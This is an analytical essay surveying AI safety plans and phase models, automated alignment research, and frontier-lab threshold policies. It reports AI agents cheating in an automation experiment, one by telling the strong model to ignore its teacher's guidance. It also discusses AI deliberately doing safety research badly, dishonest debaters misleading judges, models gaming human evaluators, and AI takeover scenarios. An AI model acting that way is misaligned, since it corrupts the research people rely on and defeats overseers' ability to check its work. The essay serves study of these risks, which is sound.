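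All this depends on careful developers keeping their lead. They could lose it if reckless developers spent more, or if alignment methods stopped working on stronger systems. Even if they kept it, a few dangerous systems might do catastrophic harm despite a much larger number of safe ones. IAIA would then urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. Karnofsky thinks this would require strong relationships with governments beforehand, because a government that heard the warning might try to build the most advanced AI before its rivals do. As a last resort, Magma might deploy AI that carries a real risk of catastrophe if others were about to deploy something more dangerous. He sets a high bar for this because any company would be biased towards thinking it should go first.

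Phase 3 begins when there is very little risk that anyone will deploy misaligned AI. The main danger is then that people will use obedient AI to seize power and make a bad political order permanent. If several groups could dominate the world, IAIA might broker a settlement under which they governed different regions. If the world still resembled today's, Karnofsky would have developers concentrate on making people more capable and more inclined to care about everyone's good.

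Two forecasters who later worked through the scenario put Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at only 25 and 56 per cent, even though the company has good intentions and a head start. The more pessimistic forecaster also thought that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would lower it only from 75 per cent to about 73 per cent. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that a sensible division of labour is far from enough if alignment is hard.

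### One company's checklist

*The Checklist* (2024) is a plan for a single company by Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic. The plan is a personal view, and Bowman expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. It has three chapters, divided by how capable the company's best models are. In chapter 1, the models fall short of transformative AI, which Bowman defines as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. In chapter 2, the models begin to meet that standard, and AI does much of the remaining safety work. In chapter 3, the models are broadly superhuman.

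The checklist has 19 tasks for chapter 1, six for chapter 2 and none for chapter 3. Bowman left the last list empty because by then events would move too fast for the company to recover from a major error, and AI would be better than people at any remaining safety research.

The first task in chapter 1 is to stay close to the frontier, within safety limits, because a company without the most advanced models loses most of its chance to contribute. The second is to align early transformative AI well enough to use it for research. The alignment need not be perfect, because people would still make the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. But Bowman wants methods that work in products for the public, not just in an in-house research assistant that experts constantly watch.

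Since alignment may fail, the company also needs safeguards that would stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it were trying to. Researchers can test these by building small misaligned systems and letting them try to get past the safeguards. Bowman thought this work might matter as much as alignment research during chapter 1, largely because progress on it is easier to measure.

Many of the other tasks produce evidence for outsiders. As its models approach human level, the company has to write safety cases for them. Some of the evidence could come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The company should also have its tests for the next level of danger ready before its models reach it. For the written safety policy, Bowman proposes a "LeCun Test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing such dangers. If another developer adopted the policy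 and put someone in charge of it who thought the worries were mostly nonsense, the policy should still keep that developer safe, or at least make its failures obvious. Bowman would also like trusted outside bodies to judge the safety cases, and considers the lack of such bodies the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic cannot directly address.

The chapter 1 list also includes protecting the weights from all but the most sophisticated state attackers, helping governments secure critical infrastructure, preparing to halt development, and forming a policy on AI welfare.

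Chapter 2 has fewer tasks, but they are harder. Before it ends, the company must have fully solved either alignment or a related problem such as corrigibility, which means building AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. It must be able to protect its weights from attacks that the most capable states treat as a top priority, probably by disconnecting some computers from outside networks. Tests have to become fast and largely automatic, because any notable advance in research might change what a model can do. The company should release its AI to the public if it is very confident in its safeguards, and otherwise perhaps only to vetted partners. Bowman also wants it to offer tools for forecasting, education and consensus-building to help institutions cope with the upheaval.

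Bowman's chapters end when models reach a certain level of capability, even if these tasks are unfinished. Chapter 1 ends when models can replace remote workers, and chapter 2 ends when they become broadly superhuman, perhaps abruptly if AI research starts to accelerate itself. Bowman expects many chapter 1 tasks to continue into chapter 2, but does not allow for tasks to continue past the end of chapter 2. Karnofsky's first two phases end only when the work succeeds, so a company that fails at alignment stays in phase 1 however capable its models become.

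### What would count as the end

Karnofsky and Bowman focus on the years around the arrival of transformative AI. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) looks much further ahead and offers a standard for when the dangerous period is over. The book covers every existential risk, which Ord defines as anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable tyranny. Ord argues that humanity should first reach existential security, then hold a "long reflection" on what to do with its future, and only then set about achieving its potential.

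*What is existential security*, an essay on the book, quotes Ord's definition of security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". The second condition is the demanding one. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is

0.99^n

This is 37 per cent for 100 centuries and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. Humanity has already lasted about 2,000. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving forever is

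(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%

because the risks of all future centuries add up to only 10 per cent. The essay points out that a constant risk would also do if it were tiny enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year, over a trillion years, comes to about 1 per cent in total.

If a company aligned its own superintelligence but somebody else could build a misaligned one the next year, the world would not have reached existential security. It would not have reached it in Karnofsky's phase 3 either, when misaligned AI is no longer a threat but people might still use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship. Karnofsky's phases and Bowman's chapters therefore all fit inside Ord's first phase. Ord compares the immediate work to fighting the latest fire, and the lasting work to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. The lasting work requires institutions that can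 deal with new risks as they appear.

During the long reflection, people would take as much time as they needed to compare possible futures. They would need moral philosophy to judge which are best, and science, engineering, economics and political theory to judge which are feasible. Ord sees no harm in starting this work now but considers security more urgent.

AI makes this order hard to follow. To prevent a catastrophe, governments might impose surveillance strict enough to stifle free debate, or developers might have to give an AI values that nobody could later change. In either case, some of the reflection would have to come before security. Some have also suggested that an aligned AGI could do the reflecting quickly, so the second phase could be short. This is less persuasive, because faster analysis would not by itself get people to agree on the answer.

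| Phase | What ends it | Who acts | What must be finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, phase 1 | A careful company has AI that is transformative and reliably aligned | The company and an international monitor | Alignment of that AI, and enough security to keep it from thieves |
| Karnofsky, phase 2 | Hardly any risk remains that anyone will deploy misaligned AI | The company, the monitor and governments | Defences, detection and enforcement that work against reckless developers |
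| Karnofsky, phase 3 | No stated end | Governments, companies and the monitor | No deadline; the aim is to prevent seizures of power and spread the benefits |
| Bowman, chapter 1 | AI can replace remote workers | One company, with outside reviewers | Good-enough alignment, strong safeguards, tests, safety cases, security against most states |
| Bowman, chapter 2 | AI is broadly superhuman | The company, with AI doing much of the research | A full solution to alignment or corrigibility, and security against the strongest states |
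| Bowman, chapter 3 | No stated end | Governments and other legitimate institutions | No new tasks; the core safety work should be complete at the start |
| Ord, existential security | Existential risk is low and stays low | Humanity, through lasting institutions | Protection from present dangers and a reliable way to manage new ones |
| Ord, long reflection | People have judged which futures are best | Humanity, with help from many disciplines | Well-developed theories of what is good and what is feasible |
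| Ord, achieving potential | Physical limits, such as the death of the last stars | Future generations | Nothing further |

Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for a developer also called Magma, criticizes two opposite kinds of existing plans. Some describe what the world would do if everyone were competent, and others are so practical that they dismiss international governance. Karnofsky's plan could be criticized as the first kind because it relies on an agency that does not exist. Bowman's is closer to the second, though it includes outside reviewers and work with governments.

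### Objections to the checklist

The most common objection to Bowman's plan is that the middle chapter assumes what it has to show. Bowman lists the safety problems that must be solved but does not explain how to solve the hardest one, aligning AI far more capable than people. One critic compared the plan to a joke in which the only step between preparation and profit is a row of question marks, but accepted that a developer who carried out the whole list would leave the world in a vastly better position.

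Bowman answers that researchers in chapter 2 will be able to study models much closer to the ones they need to align, and will have human-level AI to do most of the work. That is a reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't guarantee success, and it depends on whether people can trust safety research done by AI. Another commenter would replace the question marks with AI-generated training data, arguing that good behaviour carries over to new situations more readily than capabilities do. If true, this would make the problem much easier, but it is one of the main claims in dispute.

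The timing is also a problem. AI that can replace any remote worker can replace AI researchers, so a safety researcher who replied to Bowman expects it to speed up AI research more than tenfold, and perhaps thirtyfold. Yet in chapter 2, AI is supposed to help a great deal without having set off an intelligence explosion. If the researcher is right, the company might have only months for the hardest work on the list.

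The critic would also require the strongest security earlier. A model that speeds up AI research more than fivefold would be so valuable that the most capable states would try to steal it. Bowman wants protection from such states during chapter 2, but asks for less at the start, when models might already be worth stealing.

The critic's larger disagreement is with the endpoint of Bowman's plan, which is superhuman AI, a full solution to alignment, and governments in charge. The critic would instead stop at AIs that can outcompete the best human experts, ideally by being faster and knowing more without being any smarter. People would have to be able to defer to these AIs even on questions where nobody could check the answer. The AIs would therefore need to have no hostile goals, have sound philosophical judgement, and make a real effort even when nobody could tell whether they were trying.

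The critic wants more than three years between the arrival of such AIs and the point at which competition forces anyone to build much smarter systems, and a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone builds wildly superhuman ones. The AIs could use that time to do alignment research or recommend a different course altogether. The critic estimates that human-level AI would carry about a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe with only token precautions, and thinks that substantial effort could reduce this risk considerably, though not to an acceptable level in absolute terms.

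The critic would have the United States government and its allies enforce the delay. Another commenter doubts that the government is willing or able to do this worldwide, and asks what would stop the second developer to reach human-level AI from going further. The critic replies that a company would need the government's consent anyway to build weapons powerful enough to defend against someone else's superhuman AI, so it might as well ask the government to prevent such AI. This is a fair point about companies under American law, but it does little to show that the government could stop a project in a rival state, which would probably take a treaty or the threat of force.

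Other objections concern the people in charge. Bowman defines alignment narrowly, as a developer's ability to steer its AI with confidence. A developer with that ability could still steer badly if power corrupted its leaders, if someone used AI to manipulate them, or if they were wrong about a hard philosophical question. Bowman hopes to leave the largest decisions to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, though some of these institutions may not exist yet. Critics object that this leaves open how the institutions would acquire that wisdom, and whether they would do so in time.

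The best reply in the checklist is the chapter 2 task of providing tools for better decisions. This would help, but it comes very late, when institutions already face unprecedented threats. Still, Bowman has a good reason for not giving these decisions to the company, since nobody has authorized it to make them.

Some critics also think Bowman gives AI welfare too much weight. One worries that concessions to AI systems could make a careful company less competitive and slightly less safe. The safety researcher would devote about 2.5 per cent of resources to welfare unless outside pressure required more. Bowman agrees that concessions must not undermine the core safety goals.

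### What 2026 has overtaken

The world is still in chapter 1 by Bowman's definition, because AI cannot yet replace AI researchers. But the acceleration METR found at Anthropic fits the description of chapter 2, which he expected to arrive gradually and somewhat ambiguously. Several of the plan's other assumptions have proved less accurate.

The first is that a careful company would stop if it could not show that its AI was safe. Bowman described Anthropic's policy in those terms, and it seemed to commit the company to a pause even if its rivals carried on. Anthropic removed this implied commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky, who had joined the company the year before, led the change and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a careful developer should not commit to slowing down alone, though Anthropic remains free to pause. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling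 Policy v3* (2026) treats the change as a question of trust, because the company went back on its word. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow.

Karnofsky has also moved away from part of his 2022 plan, in which Magma was supposed to make deals with other companies to reduce the pressure to race. He no longer thinks of the race as a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. With rivals that close, Magma's assumed lead of six months to two years looks optimistic.

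Bowman's checklist calls for "smoking gun" evidence when a model becomes dangerous, but tests have been less decisive than Bowman hoped. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a long "grey zone" in which nobody can show that the risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could fully automate entry-level AI research. Waiting for clear proof before each step may therefore mean acting too late.

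The security targets look unachievable in the time available. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect model weights from the strongest state attackers within about two years, short of a pause in AI development or restrictions with a similar effect. He cites the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest level of protection currently impossible. Bowman knew such security would severely restrict researchers' work, but still counted on having it before chapter 3.

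Anthropic's researchers have also come to doubt that alignment will be solved on schedule. Bowman's condition for leaving chapter 2 requires the field to understand alignment well enough and to know that it does. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the field is unlikely to reach that understanding in time, and even less likely to know if it has.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) replaces the checklist's open-ended goals with smaller, dated ones. As of May 2026, these included systematic checks, by October, of whether its models behave as intended, and close monitoring, by January 2027, of all its important AI development work, largely by AI. Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of the goals by then. But after initial discussions,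 it doubted that isolated networks, a measure Bowman suggested for chapter 2, would be feasible within one to two years. It also did not expect to complete a broad security upgrade until July 2027, some months after the automation might begin.

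## What can be left for AI systems to solve later?

In the second chapter of Bowman's plan, AI does most of the remaining safety research, and most other phase plans rely on something similar at some stage. If this works, much of the work people could do today is hardly worth the effort, because AI will soon do it faster and better. But some problems will arrive before AI can help solve them, and AI may be no help if nobody can trust it.

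### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that alignment is not the only problem that needs attention now. Advanced AI, they say, would force a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, and people would have to make some of them before they had an aligned superintelligence to consult. They are responding to the view that we can focus on alignment alone because a misaligned superintelligence would take control and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one would solve the rest for us.

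The argument rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. The research labour that AI can supply therefore grows much faster:

10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year

This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But they expect AI to match the whole human research effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner. If growth then slowed to fivefold a year, research effort would still rise about ten-million-fold over the next ten years. In their model, a 600-fold rise is enough to fit a century of technological progress, at the recent pace, into a decade, even allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work.

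Laboratories and slow experiments would not multiply at the same rate, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is a guess. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, extra labour soon stops helping, just as extra labour in AI research might soon stop helping without more computing power. They answer that mathematics, computer science and some kinds of biology need few physical experiments, and that fast progress in those fields could make up a century's worth overall. This is true of the total, but a century of progress in mathematics would not bring the same dangers as one in weapons.

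To show what the compression would mean for decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United States drops the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so it would be like living through the century at its real pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

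### Which problems can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the developments that matter most "grand challenges". They would prepare now for any challenge that will arise before AI can help with it, or that people can only address during an earlier window of opportunity. By this test, most of the challenges they list need preparation now.

| Challenge | Example | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
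| AI takeover | A misaligned system behaves well until it can seize control | Arises early |
| Destructive technology | Engineered pathogens, or swarms of insect-sized drones | Arises early |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI argues persuasively for false claims | Arises early |
| Concentration of power | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with loyal AI | Arises early, and the opportunity closes early |
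| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety overtake careful ones | Opportunity closes early |
| Lock-in of values | A regime builds its ideology into AI that never changes its mind | Opportunity closes early |
| Digital minds | The law treats AI that may be conscious as mere property | Opportunity closes early |
| Space | One country claims most of the solar system's resources | Opportunity closes early |

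Opportunities close early partly because some things, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing a head of government, take years however good the advice is. Early rules also tend to last. The most recent major space treaty has barely changed in nearly 60 years, so the next one might still apply when robots start mining asteroids.

The search for new drugs is one example of work that can wait. A hundred chemists working for three years contribute 300 years of labour. AI that did the work of 100,000 chemists would match that in about a day, so the chemists' work is valuable mainly for the patients it helps before such AI arrives. Clinical trials are different because doctors would still have to give each drug to people and wait months for the results, so faster ways of running and approving trials are worth setting up in advance.

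An agreement to share power, for example, cannot wait. Suppose that one country has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence before its only rival, and that the winner could take control of all the world's resources. The two could agree to split the resources 80:20 whoever wins. Suppose also that the value of resources to a country rises with their square root, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

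| | Leading country | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before the race, with no agreement | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Before the race, with an agreement to split 80:20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| After the leading country wins and keeps everything | 1.00 | 0 |
| After the leading country wins and shares | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Both countries gain if they agree to share before either has won. Once the leading country has won, it would lose 0.11 by sharing, so it has no reason to offer. The same loss would give it a reason to break an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very hard. The chance to reach an agreement may end early, and it isn't clear that it exists now.

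They leave nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences until later, because both will probably arrive late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in them. For now, they suggest agreeing on a trigger that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They would also let civil servants use the best models, since a government that bans them would get no help from AI, however good it was. They also suggest speeding up AI algorithms now, which would leave less room for a sudden jump later but would shorten the time available for their other suggestions.

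### Crunch time

Cotra calls the period when AI help would matter most "crunch time". It begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company and ends when AI becomes too powerful for people to control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said it might last about 12 months by default.

During that interval, Cotra would redirect as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it. Some AIs would work on aligning their successors. Others would find and patch flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploit them, or work on detecting new pathogens and making medicines and protective equipment. She would also use AI to help people reason and negotiate, which would apply to many of the political problems on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list.

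The plan would not work in a fast takeoff, because it requires an interval long enough to notice and use, which Cotra puts at six months or more. AI might also acquire its abilities in an unhelpful order. Companies train their models hardest on coding and AI research, so the models could excel at those and still be poor at moral philosophy or policy design. Cotra's partial answer is that AI skilled at AI research could train other AI to fill the gaps. But she would start stockpiling masks and vaccines now, because that takes a long time however clever the planners are.

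OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do much of the work of making later AI safe. Cotra thinks this plan is most likely to fail because the companies never carry it out. According to her, none of them has said what share of its AI labour or staff would go to safety at that stage. A company whose AI could do the work of 100,000 highly skilled people might assign the equivalent of only 100 people to safety. Over 12 months, that would be 100 person-years of work, compared with 50,000 if it assigned half.

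Without outside pressure, competition makes companies unlikely to use a large share of their computing power for safety. An agreement among them to use half might break competition law. If a government required it, inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research, and few regulators have the technical knowledge to do that. Cotra suggests that companies raise the share in steps as their AI improves, so that they don't have to reorganise everything at their busiest time.

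Charities could pay for some of the work. More than 80 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries at the time of the interview, and Cotra, then a senior adviser there, thought most of the money might eventually go on AI labour instead. But the leading company could refuse to sell access to its best model, or base the price on what it could earn by using the same chips to build a better one. Cotra suggested that funders buy chips, or shares that would rise with the price of computing power.

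She doesn't think a year would be enough, and would much rather spread the transition over ten or twenty years. Even then, the protective work would be a major reason for the extra time.

### AI for AI safety

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes the same opportunity by capability instead of by date. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough, given the defences in place, to disempower humanity. Stronger defences would widen the sweet spot, but he is not sure that people will be able to benefit from it, especially for long.

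Carlsmith's plan relies on a simple model from an earlier essay. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, which runs up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a cave full of poisonous slime. Safety research is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch that reveals it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

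"AI for AI safety" means using AI labour to improve all three. Besides doing alignment research, AI could forecast the dangers of the next model or help states monitor an agreement to stop developing AI. But Carlsmith notes that if states could already stop and merely lack the will, it isn't clear how much AI labour would help.

He also proposes intermediate goals, or "waystations", that should make the rest of the path easier. He is most interested in AI that does alignment research. Others include a global pause, a large advance in understanding what happens inside AI models, and people with greatly enhanced abilities, possibly as computer emulations of human brains. By his account, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, favour a pause followed by enhanced people. This plan avoids having to trust AI, because enhanced people would start with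 human motives. But emulating a brain might take a long time, so the plan probably depends on a long pause. Automated alignment research could begin with existing models.

### When could people hand over the work?

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives the most optimistic answer. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They only need to build AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People could still understand its work, because it would be working at their level in their own field. If people could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, so could this AI.

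In Redwood Research's plan for Magma, this process ends when human researchers become obsolete. AI then does both the development and the safety work, and the technical staff can retire. The plan lists this as one outcome its careful developer could aim for. Another is a long coordinated pause.

Such a handover requires more than better AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers three possible obstacles: people may be unable to evaluate the research, the AI may secretly work against them, or there may not be enough time and computing power. A system could therefore outperform every human researcher at running experiments and still be unfit to take over if nobody could tell whether its conclusions were sound.

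In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) objects to waiting for a handover because companies will meanwhile keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including the research that produces more capable AI. Each generation therefore has to be safe enough for the work it does. He expects AI to help with the many rounds of experiments this will take, but not to remove the need for them.

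### Must people already trust the AI?

The central objection to all these plans is that they seem circular. If people don't know how to make AI trustworthy, they can't trust an AI to work out how. A power-seeking system would have good reason to do alignment research badly.

Cotra replies that the objection applies beyond alignment. A misaligned system would also have reason to do bad work on biodefence, because it might want to threaten people with a pathogen later, and on tools for clear thinking, because people who thought more clearly might notice that it was misaligned. She doesn't assume that the first such systems are trustworthy, and hopes that developers can monitor and restrict them closely enough to get honest work out of them. But she thinks that checking everything would slow the work to human speed, while checking less would give the AI an opportunity to take over.

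*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that avoids circularity by moving in small steps, so that no AI agent has to assess one far more capable than itself. Researchers first confirm that an early agent has no hidden aims. That agent then helps them collect evidence about whether a slightly more capable successor is safe. If it is, the successor helps to assess the next one, and people hand over more of the work at each step.

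The weakness of a chain is that every link has to hold. If each assessment had a 3 per cent chance of passing a misaligned agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be

1 − 0.97^10 = 26%

In the paper, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear answers. Others are "fuzzy", meaning experts may reasonably disagree about whether the work is good, and for some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what a set of tests implies about a future superintelligence is one of these. Training on human approval then teaches agents to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors are mostly ones people miss.

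Combining the evidence is also a fuzzy task. Suppose that a safety assessment uses five tests, each of which catches a misaligned agent 80 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2^5 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

If all five tests depend on the same assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and none of them works when it is false, then all five would miss a misaligned agent about 10 per cent of the time, even if each still caught 80 per cent overall. That is more than 300 times as often as if the tests failed independently. Agents that share their training and weights are likely to share assumptions too, and they could produce far more studies than people could check for common flaws.

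AI systems might also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent could put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Human researchers also make errors, but in most sciences later experiments correct them. In alignment, the correction might come only after someone has released a dangerous system.

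### Experiments with AI alignment researchers

Two experiments in 2026 tested how well AI does the more measurable part of the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for AI smarter than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it reached its full potential.

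Two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and scored 0.23. The AI agents scored 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, there was no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore its teacher.

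The second experiment came closer to ordinary alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tackle ten common faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

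gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, equivalent to a model improving from 0.40 to 0.91. The results of their best methods ranged from 26 per cent of the gap for flattery to 96 per cent for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The methods also worked on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

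For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their ideas closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap on deception. They could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts at that fault alone, so the comparison is weak evidence of who has better ideas. It does show how much cheap trial and error can achieve. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

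The most relevant result for a step-by-step handover came from a smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in 60 hours, close to the released version's 72 per cent. So a weaker model can correct known faults in a stronger one, but the trial covered only ten chosen faults, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

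A monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4 per cent. Like the agents, the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed whatever they would have overlooked. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of shared flaw.

Both teams deliberately chose problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues consider such work safer to automate because researchers can use a benchmark to measure whether a method works, instead of relying on fallible human judgment. But somebody has to choose the benchmark, and after the April experiment Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Models still seem poor at designing evaluations, judging by METR's November tasks.

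### Past the human level

All this evidence comes from models whose work people can still largely check. None of the data used to train or test today's models comes from a superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors and now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said AI companies' plans might work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

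A Go program trained only against one weak opponent soon learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a keen amateur player, finds that playing weaker people has the same effect on him. Alignment might go wrong in a similar way, with the human judge as the weak opponent. While the judge is better than the model, the model mostly has to do good work to please the judge, but once it surpasses the judge, it can score well in other ways.

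Having models check each other may not solve this. In an experiment at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue opposite sides of a physics problem before a judge who could not work out the answer. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater might sense that something was wrong, but the other would ask where the mistake was. Irving knows of no good solution and thinks other ways of using AI to supervise AI would probably face the same problem.

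Irving does not consider failure inevitable. If a model is close enough to good behaviour when it passes the human level, it might use its growing influence over its own training to improve further, but the same process could worsen any bad habits it starts with. Optimists at AI companies expect good behaviour to carry over as models improve. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he wouldn't rely on it. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, points out that developers who accidentally build a weak model can try again, whereas a serious alignment failure may be irreversible.

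Resolution plans instead to use AI heavily for mathematical theory, because people can verify a proof they could never have found. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is likewise most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. However, a theorem about a superintelligence would apply only to a simplified model of it, and someone would still have to judge whether the real system resembled that model.

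## Which rules take effect when AI crosses a threshold?

The plans in the last two sections depend on somebody noticing that AI has reached the next stage and then acting differently. Under a threshold rule, a company or government decides in advance what it will measure and how it will respond if an AI system reaches a certain value. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached one of the most serious thresholds they had set for themselves, so there is now some evidence of how such rules work.

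### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no real risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might describe a dangerous process but helped with it no more than a search engine would. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act autonomously at a low level. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 and above later. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

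Little of that structure remains. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how it went.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards, no longer a class of models. Tests need not leave a sixfold margin of effective compute below the danger point. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. |
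| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. |
| February 2026 | Future levels disappear. Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. |
| July 2026 | Faster AI research counts only if the overall pace of AI progress doubles. |

Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are good. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could confidently predict what a model trained with six times the effective compute could do, and it admitted that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the margin. But nearly every change made the policy easier to comply with, and the May 2025 change came in the month Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model.

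The company still uses "ASL-3" for protections it has in place. For more capable models, it found lists of required controls too rigid and now describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. At the threshold for AI that automates research, for example, a developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

### The threshold for automated research

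Anthropic will consider this threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation, and that the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, then

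normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81

The July revision matters when progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose new ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would run at half its old pace, and AI restored the old pace. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace would be flat and might stay flat. This fits the rule's purpose of detecting the start of an intelligence explosion. It also means that a company could depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

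In a filing for investors on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the decision rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was not certain. Acting on a forecast is sensible, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't published it.

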